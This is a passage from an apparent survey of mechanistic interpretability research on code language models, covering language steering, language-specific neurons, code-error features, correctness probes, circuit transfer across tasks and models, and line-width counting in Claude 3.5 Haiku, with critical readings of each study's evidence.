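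### Directions and neurons instead of whole components

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a hand-chosen vocabulary at a single position, with two budgets and one default language. They also say their steering results apply only to the method they used. Rahman and colleagues had much more success with a different steering method, although both studies include Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

Rahman and colleagues computed the average difference in the residual stream between Python and C++ prompts after each layer. They used half of their prompts to find the layer where adding this difference worked best, then tested that layer on the other half. The prompts were programming problems without a function signature, so nothing in them named a language. Adding the difference moved all three models, which had seven or eight billion parameters, towards the chosen language.

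Several differences could explain why the two studies' results differ. Kumar and colleagues had to overcome a tag that named Python, while a neutral prompt leaves the choice open. They also steered only the components that their search had selected. A direction in the residual stream can represent the choice of language even if hundreds of components each contribute a little, so steering at one layer can succeed even if there is no compact circuit.

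The standard of success also differed. Rahman and colleagues asked another language model to judge which language or library each output used, but didn't measure whether the code worked, so an unfinished C++ program could still count as a success. In a test on plotting libraries, steering too strongly made the outputs repetitive or incomplete.

Changing individual neurons has given mixed results. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, tried to make models write C++ by altering the MLP weight most active for a C++ token, but the effect depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the model's size. They then developed a method that chooses among several steering directions for each prompt, and report that it reliably favoured C++ in a three-billion-parameter model. They quantify improvements in the accuracy of the classifiers that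 choose the direction, but not in the share of programs written in C++.

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) found much stronger effects by removing neurons. They scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the loss gradient, which estimates how much a change in the neuron would affect the model's predictions. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 315 Go-specific neurons, about 0.02% of the total. The table shows the percentage of problems that the model solved within three attempts.

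| Neurons set to zero | Go | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.76% | 46.34% | 40.85% |
| 315 specific to Go | 4.27% | 44.51% | 43.90% |
| 315 chosen at random | 32.93% | 48.17% | 42.68% |
| 4,656 specific to Python | 26.83% | 7.93% | 9.15% |
| 4,656 chosen at random | 31.10% | 37.80% | 37.20% |

The neurons for Go affected almost only Go, but those for Python hurt JavaScript almost as much as they hurt Python. How clearly a language stands out may also depend on how neurons are scored. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which uses a different score that ignores the loss, reports language-specific neurons for most languages in Llama 3.1, but not for Java or C#.

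These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues, who treated each MLP as a single unit. A few hundred neurons scattered over many layers would be a tiny part of each MLP, so a search that ablates or patches whole layers could easily miss them. Yin and colleagues also measured whether a model could still write working code in a language, not whether it would choose that language. Without the 315 neurons, the model may write faulty Go or switch to another language, and it would fail the tests either way. Checking which language the failed programs were in would show which happened.

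## Features that respond to errors in code

The pass rates that Yin and colleagues measured show how often a model writes faulty code, but not whether anything inside the model responds to the fault. Suppose a function ends with the misspelled line `return left + rihgt`. A feature detects the error if its activation changes when the model reads `rihgt`. It can cause errors if changing its activation makes the model write faulty code. To explain the error, researchers would have to go further and trace the steps that led the model to write `rihgt`.

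### The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic reported the best-known example of error detection in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of undisclosed size. In an SAE with about a million features, one feature activates on the typo `rihgt` in a Python function that adds two numbers.

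The feature also activates on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not in an English request for directions, so it isn't a general typo detector. It also responds to other code errors, such as division by zero, a string passed where a function needs an integer, a write to a null pointer and the false assertion `1==2`. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, though they suspect that many other features represent errors too.

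Researchers tested the feature's influence by fixing its activation at a multiple of its maximum. Each prompt was a transcript of a Python session that defined the function `add` and then called `add(1, 2)`.

| Function in the prompt | Feature | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled | Unchanged | An error message: `rihgt` is not defined |
| Misspelled | −5 × maximum | `3`, the result of the correct function |
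| Misspelled, with an extra `>>>` at the end | −5 × maximum | The function again, without the misspelling |
| Correct | 3 × maximum | A false error message: `+` does not support two integers |

The feature clearly influences the output, but in most of these tests the output is what a Python interpreter would print. The feature may therefore represent an expectation that an error message will follow, which would explain why it also activates on programs that exit with an error code but not on English typos. None of the tests made Sonnet write a bug, and only the rewritten function shows an effect on code that the model writes. The researchers note that this result depends on the details of the prompt.

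Setting the feature to −5 times its maximum is also unnatural, because feature activations in this type of SAE are never negative. Setting the feature to zero would show more directly whether Sonnet needs it to predict the error message.

The code-error label may not fit all of the feature's activity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, warns that naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly gives a false sense of security. A commenter on the post adds that if the code-error label fits only the feature's strongest activations, removing the feature would also damage the model's other abilities.

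### Selecting features that predict failure

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Tahimic and Cheng looked for features linked to a model's own mistakes. They used the base version of Gemma-2 2B and MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 basic Python problems. Each prompt contained a problem description, three test cases and the line `# Solution:`. An answer counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and the model answered 29.9% of the problems correctly.

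The researchers read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so at best these features predict that the model will fail rather than detect an error in its answer.

Tahimic and Cheng discarded features that were active on more than 2% of a general text sample. They then searched all 26 layers, using half of the problems. To find features for prediction, they compared how strongly each feature activated before right and wrong answers, counting only the prompts where it was active:

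*t* = difference between the two average activations / standard error of that difference

To find features for steering, they compared how often each feature was active:

separation = share of one group with the feature active − share of the other group

The best feature for right answers had a separation of 0.221. A feature active before 60% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones would have a separation of 0.22, and one active before every right answer and no wrong ones would score 1.

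The best predictors of right and wrong answers both had an AUC of about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Tahimic and Cheng nevertheless call the prediction of errors reliable, because its F1 score was 0.821. That score depends heavily on how often the model fails. About 70% of answers are wrong, so a rule that always predicts failure has a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, and its F1 score is

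2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824

| Predicting | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of always predicting this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Right answers | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The last column doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the model represents errors but has no matching representation of correctness. The predictor of wrong answers does no better than the trivial rule, because it flags about 98% of all problems. The predictor of right answers does slightly better than that rule. The F1 score for wrong answers also rose to 0.986 as the researchers made the model's sampling more random, but it would rise automatically if nearly every answer then failed.

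### Steering towards right answers, and removing the feature

Tahimic and Cheng steered the model by adding the direction of the best right-answer feature to the residual stream at a strength of 29, which they had chosen to fix as many wrong answers as possible. In one example, the original model wrote a character-counting function that returned zero for each character, and the steered model wrote a loop that counted them. Steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong answers but made 14.66% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, steering on 1,000 problems would fix about 28 answers and break about 44, lowering the pass rate from 29.9% to about 28.3%.

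Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the predictor expects a failure. But if the predictor flags 98% of problems, the model would still be steered on almost all of them.

Steering with the best wrong-answer feature needed a strength of 287 and made the model repeat the digit 8. The tokens this feature raises most are mainly variants of "eight". The output fails the tests, but it doesn't show how the model makes programming mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that their method failed to find a useful feature for wrong answers.

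They also removed each feature's direction by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could write in that direction. Removing the right-answer direction made 83.6% of the right answers wrong, compared with 19.0% for a control feature that didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Without the right-answer direction, the model wrote only comments or nothing at all.

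This shows that Gemma can't write code without the direction, but not that the direction represents correctness, since a model that writes no code fails every test. The feature most strongly promotes spaces, tabs and comment markers, which suggests that it helps start or lay out code.

Removing the wrong-answer direction fixed 2.2% of Gemma's wrong answers, while removing the control direction fixed 5.5%. Some wrong answers therefore become right after an unrelated change to the model, so studies that report a few corrected programs need a control.

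### Judging each line from an attribution graph

An attribution graph contains more information than one feature, and a researcher can build one for each line as the model writes it. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, did this for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B on MBPP problems in Python, Java and C++. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace each MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLP using sparse features. Then estimate how much each token and feature contributes to later features and to the output. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
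2. Reduce the graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features it contains, how strong its edges are and how many paths run through its busiest node.
3. Train a classifier, built from decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the line is correct.

The table shows AUC as a percentage. The eight baselines include the probability of the model's top token, the entropy of its predictions and measures of how hidden states change from layer to layer.

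| Language | CodeCircuit | Top-token probability | Best of the eight baselines | CodeCircuit trained on another language, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Java | 68.1 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 62.2 |
| C++ | 72.2 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 59.3 |

CodeCircuit does much better than the model's own output probability. But it is trained on labelled lines, while the baselines are mostly ready-made confidence scores. The comparison doesn't include a simple probe trained on the same labels, so it can't show that the graph is worth the considerable computation it requires. Most of the advantage disappears when the training and test languages differ.

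The classifier could also be partly estimating a line's position in the program. He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each line and told it to mark every line after the first violation as wrong, so later lines are labeled wrong more often. Graphs for later lines also tend to be larger, because the model has read more tokens. AUC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 on longer Python programs. He and colleagues credit the richer internal activity on longer programs, but an effect of position would produce the same pattern. A baseline that used only the line number would help separate the two explanations.

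### Simple probes and the model's own confidence

A simple probe can predict well whether a model's code will fail. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained one on Qwen3-4B's activations for 444 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Di Cicco read the activations at the last token of the prompt, as Tahimic and Cheng did. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881 on problems it had not seen.

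Long prompts often describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every dimension, the probe still had an AUC of 0.842. The probe may still be detecting problem difficulty from other cues, such as topic. Di Cicco didn't compare it with the model's output probability or with a classifier given only the problem's text.

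This probe scored 0.881, against about 0.6 for the SAE features. The gap is suggestive, but the models and benchmarks differ. The probe also uses the whole residual stream, while Tahimic and Cheng used one feature at a time and reported no probe for comparison.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison with output probability in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They subtracted a model's hidden states on incorrect programs from those on correct ones, extracted the main direction of these differences, and used it to pick the one correct program out of four. The table shows the range of results across four models with seven to eight billion parameters.

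| Method of choosing | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.5% | 30.6% |
| Average log-probability of the code | 5–6% | 21–37% |
| The model's stated confidence | 24–41% | 7–41% |
| Direction in the hidden states | 50–56% | 41–61% |

A score of 5% is far worse than chance, so something other than correctness must be affecting the probabilities. The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models had written the three wrong ones. Models may give higher probability to code that a model wrote. The pairs used to find the direction had the same imbalance, so the direction may partly separate reference solutions from model-written code.

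Authorship can't fully explain the results, because the direction also helped rank several answers from the same model. On HumanEval, ranking with the direction raised the share of problems solved by an average of 21.3% over a single answer, compared with 17.7% for a model trained to rank answers.

In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) removed most of the differences between the programs in each pair. They made one small edit to each reference solution, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, and kept the edited version if it failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, directions from these pairs scored 83.3% on new pairs of the same kind. But they scored only 19.6% at picking the correct program from the original four options, compared with 56.7% for directions from the original pairs and 25% for chance. On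 HumanEval the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

We would expect this if the original direction relied on authorship, but another result counts against that explanation. When the researchers also added faulty programs that a language model had rewritten, which should have restored some of the difference in style, the BigCodeBench score stayed at 19.0%. They suggest instead that recognising a damaged copy of a solution and judging an independent attempt are different abilities. They also warn that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

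Some newer studies address parts of this problem. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) retrains its probes on shuffled labels to check that they aren't fitting a pattern of their own. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) trains probes on the model's hidden states for individual lines of code, which is closer to detecting a particular error than predicting failure from the prompt is.

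### From a signal to the cause of a bug

He and colleagues also tried to correct a bug by changing the model's activations. Gemma had written a binary search containing `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, so the loop could run forever. The attribution graph pointed to one feature in the middle layers, which they interpreted as "greedy matching". When they set it to zero, the model wrote the correct line.

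This experiment goes beyond detection because it changed whether the model wrote the bug. But it is a single example without a control feature, and in Tahimic and Cheng's control, an unrelated change also corrected some of Gemma's answers. The researchers could repeat the test on many bugs and compare the suspected feature with equally active ones.

Even a reliable correction would not explain why the feature was active. Researchers could follow the graph's edges back to the tokens that activated it, then change those tokens and check whether the bug disappears. The graph might still miss the cause, because it treats attention as fixed. If the model wrote the wrong variable name because a head attended to the wrong line, the graph could show that the name came from that line but not why the head attended to it.

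The parentheses studies come closer to explaining an error. They identify a head in CodeLlama, L27H24, that promotes the wrong token, but neither tested whether that head causes the model's errors.

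## What carries over between tasks, languages and models

Most of the findings so far come from one task, one programming language and one model. They could carry over in five ways:

- to new inputs of the same task, such as longer lists
- to other tasks in the same model
- to other programming languages
- to other models
- between code and ordinary text

A motif, specific components or only a research method may carry over. A motif is an arrangement of steps, such as copying a name to a later token, where another head can find it. Two models can use different heads for the same motif. Specific components can carry over between tasks in one model, or between models when one started as a copy of the other. For example, L30H0 favours the right number of parentheses in CodeLlama and, less reliably, in Llama 2, but there is no reason to expect head 0 in layer 30 of an unrelated model to resemble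 it. A method can work on a new task even if it finds different components. RASteer improved some arithmetic results, but it used heads ranked separately for arithmetic, so this is not evidence that arithmetic and parentheses share heads.

The table compares the earlier cases. "Method" means researchers used the same method on several models without showing that the models share components. A dash means they did not report a test.

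| Case | New inputs | Other tasks | Other languages | Other models | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring circuit | Partly | One head has three functions | – | – | – |
| L30H0 | Yes, on two sets of prompts | – | – | Partly, in Llama 2 | – |
| Quote circuit (sparse model) | Mostly, on ordinary Python | – | – | Partly, through a bridge | – |
| List circuit (sparse model) | Explains errors on long lists | – | – | Similar errors, cause unclear | – |
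| Type steering | Yes, on new code | – | Well for renamed types, less well for other edits | Method | – |
| TinySQL circuits | Vary between prompts | Five heads recur at every level | – | Method, with weaker results | – |
| Python-default circuits | Unclear on natural code | – | Mostly no | No | – |
| Code-error feature | Yes, on many kinds of error | – | Yes, in C and Scheme | – | No response to an English typo |

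The last column is almost empty, and few entries show two models using the same components. Most of the direct tests of transfer use tasks other than code. They show how far a circuit can carry over, but a circuit for code might behave differently.

### Several mechanisms within one task

A circuit search returns one circuit for a whole set of prompts, even if the model handles some of them differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* how easily researchers could miss this. They mixed addition with an unrelated task, entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for a circuit on each task alone and on an equal mixture, keeping 5% of the model's connections each time.

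| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both tasks mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The entity-binding and addition circuits each do poorly on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 55% are shared only with the entity-binding circuit, 15% only with the addition circuit, and 28% with both. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a model uses one mechanism for all the prompts.

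The researchers then tested whether this could happen within a single task. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in a sentence or which box the prompt asked about. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. A circuit failed if it scored worse than the other version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

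Across three models, circuits carried over in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs of task versions, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in seven. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93, which fell to 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform, carried over in both directions in all nine comparisons. A finding about copying a repeated identifier may therefore generalise better than one about retrieving a variable's value.

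A failure does not prove that the model uses different components. The search keeps a fixed share of connections, so one that matters in both versions can fall just below the cut-off in one of them. Even the pairs in which neither circuit carried over had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for those in which both did. (Overlap here is the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit, so identical circuits score 1.)

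Rai and colleagues propose first grouping the prompts by which connections matter most on each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. The grouping largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had carried over. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Grouping prompts this way for CodeLlama could provide evidence about whether the model handles shallow and deep nesting differently.

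### Components that many tasks share

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), an early study of reuse, compared two text tasks in GPT-2 Medium: indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects. In the coloured objects task, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour.

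Both tasks involve copying one of several candidates from the prompt. In both, some heads detect a repeated word, and later heads, called mover heads, copy the answer. In the name task, inhibition heads direct the movers by reducing their attention to the repeated name, whereas in the colour task, other heads direct them by passing on information about the object in the question. Of the 32 heads that mattered in either task, 25 mattered in both.

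GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time on the colour task. The inhibition heads were active here too, but they spread their effect over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle-layer heads to act more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the name circuit, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap between the two circuits alone.

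Two circuits can also overlap because both contain components that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this with six tasks and five models of two to four billion parameters. The tasks included addition, logic and science questions, but not code. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10% of components. A task's circuit contained the components selected in at least half of its examples. They then repeated the procedure with individual neurons.

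They measured two properties:

- **Consistency:** the share of each example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- **Specificity gap:** the accuracy lost on a task when they removed its own circuit, minus the average loss when they removed another task's circuit.

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the gap is one point.

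| Unit | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Whole components recur across a task's examples, but removing the circuit they form for one task harms other tasks about as much as that task. Neurons are far more specific to a task, but few of them recur across its examples. SAE features in Gemma-2 2B behaved much like neurons. A second search method showed the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons, but the two methods often selected different components. Their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

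Most of the shared components are MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in all six circuits were MLPs. Removing a whole MLP removes everything it does for every task, so the low specificity does not show that two tasks use the same computation inside it.

The results also do not refute Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads. They note that in GPT-2 small, the circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the name circuit, so not every pair of tasks overlaps. But a high overlap must be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks before it can count as evidence of a shared algorithm. The five heads that recur in every TinySQL circuit have not been tested this way. If they are specific to SQL, removing them should harm the model's SQL much more than it harms the children's stories the model originally learned to write.

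### The same arithmetic in symbols, words and Python

Arithmetic is a good test of transfer between code and ordinary text because the same problem can appear in both. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models problems written in symbols, words and Python. Every answer was a whole number below 1,000, which these models write as a single token.

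The format had a large effect on multiplication:

| Model | Symbols | Words | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

Earlier research had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron might raise the probability of answers between 150 and 180, and another that of answers ending in 4. Together, many such neurons can make one answer the most likely, even though no single neuron calculates it.

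Naganna and colleagues looked for neurons shared across three formats, focusing on the later layers at the last token before the answer. They used patching to rank neurons separately for each format, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. In Llama 3 8B, they kept roughly 100 to 500 of these neurons per layer and set all other neurons in the later layers to their average values. The model still performed nearly as well as the full model on addition and subtraction. Removing only the shared neurons severely impaired performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

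The researchers then found problems that the model solved in Python but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction and 80–85% on multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. The results were similar when the successful run used words, but less consistent for division. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that most failures occur because its activations are wrong.

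The repairs may have a simpler explanation. If the answer is 437, the shared neurons raise the logit of `437` in the successful run, so copying their activations could produce that answer regardless of how the model computed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model selects the answer token in a similar way in both formats, but weaker evidence that the earlier steps are the same. If the simpler explanation is right, copying activations from a different problem should make the model give that problem's answer.

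The formats may differ most in the attention heads and earlier layers, which the study did not examine. Naganna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an attention circuit that moves numbers to the last token failed on word problems and code.

The shared neurons can also respond to different patterns in different formats. The researchers classified each neuron by the patterns it responded to, such as a range of answers or a pattern of digits. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same classification in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher, and the classifications for any two formats had an average overlap of 0.75.

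### Representations shared between programming languages

Type steering worked partly across Python and TypeScript, but it did not reveal which components the languages share. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo looked for attention heads that link variables to their types in three languages that write types differently (`x: int` in Python, `int x` in Java and `x int` in Go). In Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia-2.8B, they found heads that always attended most strongly from a variable's name to its type in all three languages.

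They then trained small classifiers to read a variable's type from the residual stream after these heads. A classifier trained on one language was 72–100% accurate on the other two. When they set the heads' outputs to zero, accuracy fell to 20–75%. The next table shows the effect of zeroing the heads when they trained and tested a classifier on the same language.

| Language | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J 6B | Pythia-2.8B |
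|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 100% → 55% | 100% → 30% | 100% → 44% |
| Java | 100% → 85% | 100% → 95% | 100% → 98% |
| Go | 100% → 40% | 100% → 85% | 100% → 91% |

The heads carry much of the type information that the Python classifier uses, but the Java classifier remains accurate without them. Information about Java types must therefore also reach the variable's name by another route. North and colleagues suggest that the classifiers for Java and Go may rely instead on features specific to those languages, but the result for Go in Llama 2 does not fit this explanation.

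The experiment shows only what a classifier can read from the model's activations. The researchers trained the classifiers on the intact model, so removing the heads may have produced activations unlike those in the training data. They report no comparison with removing random heads, and they did not test whether the model made mistakes with types after the removal.

North and colleagues also speculate that models may convert other languages into a Python-like form before processing them. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* reports evidence that does not favour this idea. The paper uses 581 code snippets, each available in seven languages, and measures how often two versions of the same snippet have more similar activations in CodeLlama-7B and Llama 3.1 8B than versions of different snippets. C# matched the other languages best overall, and Python matched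 them less well. The versions use the same variable names, which may account for some of the similarity.

The same study applied the logit lens to the models as they translated code. From about the middle layer, English words and programming keywords became likely next tokens, and the correct token overtook them only in later layers. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, the words in its middle layers included `range`, `until` and `interval`, which are not keywords in either language. This could mean the model represents the idea of looping over a range separately from any one language's syntax. But the logit lens can only express a representation as tokens, so a concept not tied to English could still appear as English words.

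Removing neurons gives more direct evidence of sharing. The researchers selected about 400 neurons for each language, based on how rarely they were active on other languages. Removing the English neurons did little harm to the model's performance on code. For some programming languages, such as C#, the researchers struggled to find neurons they could remove without harming performance on other programming languages. Yin and colleagues similarly found that removing Python neurons harmed performance on JavaScript. Such neurons may represent shared programming concepts, but they could also process syntax common to the languages, such as the braces and semicolons of C# and Java.

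### Circuits after further training

Further training may preserve a model's circuits. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 7B with several fine-tuned versions of it on entity tracking, the same kind of task as the one about objects in boxes. They found that largely the same circuit performed the task in all of the models. The fine-tuned models did better mainly because they handled information about the correct object's position better. A circuit in Llama 2 is therefore a reasonable starting point for studying CodeLlama, although this study used English text.

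Changing how a model generates text can alter its circuits much more. An ordinary language model writes from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two ordinary models with the masked diffusion models made from them, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and Llama 2 7B with DiffuLLaMA.

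For each task, the table shows the overlap between the two models' sets of 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. It also shows the average layer of the important components, weighted by their effects.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, Llama and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
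| Choosing a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in missing text | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means Qwen and Dream share about 320 of their top 1,000 connections. On the number task, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, they share only about 16. Removing the shared connections reduced accuracy on the name task to 28.1%, compared with 92.4% when the researchers removed the same number of other connections at random.

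Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of a circuit when the answer depends only on earlier text. The change in depth supports this better than the overlap in connections does. Qwen and Dream share more connections when filling in missing text than in the name task, and Llama and DiffuLLaMA share few on any task. The comparison also covers only problems that both models in a pair solved, which were about 20% of the problems in the number task.

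None of these tasks involved code. Filling a gap in a program also depends on the code after the gap, so a converted model might do this in earlier layers too.

### Counting brackets and counting characters

Two models can track nesting depth in very different ways. The weight-sparse model estimates the depth of a list from an average over the whole context, which causes context dilution. The two-layer bracket model that Friedman and colleagues trained instead computes the depth at each position.

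Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe a more elaborate way of counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Source code, emails and other documents often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will end, the model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, how wide lines can be and whether the next word will fit. Neither the character count nor the maximum width appears in the text, and tokens vary in length.

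The researchers tested Haiku on prose with line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve. The curve lies in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream, which captures 95% of the variation between the average activations for different counts. Ten features each cover part of the curve, and one of them is active between about 35 and 55 characters.

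A curve helps because attention compares two vectors by taking their dot product. If the model stored the character count and the line width as single numbers, the dot product would be their product. For a width of 50, that product would be 2,000 after 40 characters and 2,250 after 45, so it would keep rising without marking the end of the line.

Suppose instead that each number is an angle on a circle, with 2° per character, and that an attention head rotates the count forward by five characters. The dot product is then

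score = cos(2° × (count + 5 − width))

For a line width of 50 characters, the score is 0.64 after 20 characters and peaks at 1 after 45. For a width of 80, it peaks after 75. The same rotation therefore detects the approaching end of a line at any width.

Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of the model's attention heads rotate the curve in a similar way. When the current line is nearly full, these heads attend to the previous newline, where the model stores the line width. One head's output can be similar with five characters left and with 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word to predict whether the line should end.

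Several heads also combine to produce the count. Each roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last newline by the average token length, about four characters, then adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in layer 0 explain 93% of the variance in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for a different count. This changed whether the model ended the line. Removing that part had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

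Some of the difference from the list circuit probably comes from the tasks. Choosing between `]` and `]]` requires only a threshold, while breaking a line requires the model to distinguish up to 150 counts and compare them with another number. Both models do have heads that spread their attention over many tokens to estimate a quantity. CodeLlama's parenthesis task falls between the other two because the model has to track several depths. Studies of this task do not show whether the model stores depth in a single direction, on a curve or in some other way.

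Haiku also has heads that process both code and prose. In a git diff, which lists the changes to a file, `@@` marks the start of a group of changes. Some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one attend to `@@` instead. When the researchers inserted `@@` into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly code symbols or separators, such as `>>` and `}}`.

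The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they did not know to separate the current character count from the line width. They used features to find the right quantities, and could then study the curves directly. The same approach might work for nesting depth in CodeLlama. Researchers could look for features that respond to particular depths, then check whether the average activations for those depths form a curve and whether moving activations along it changes how many parentheses the model closes.
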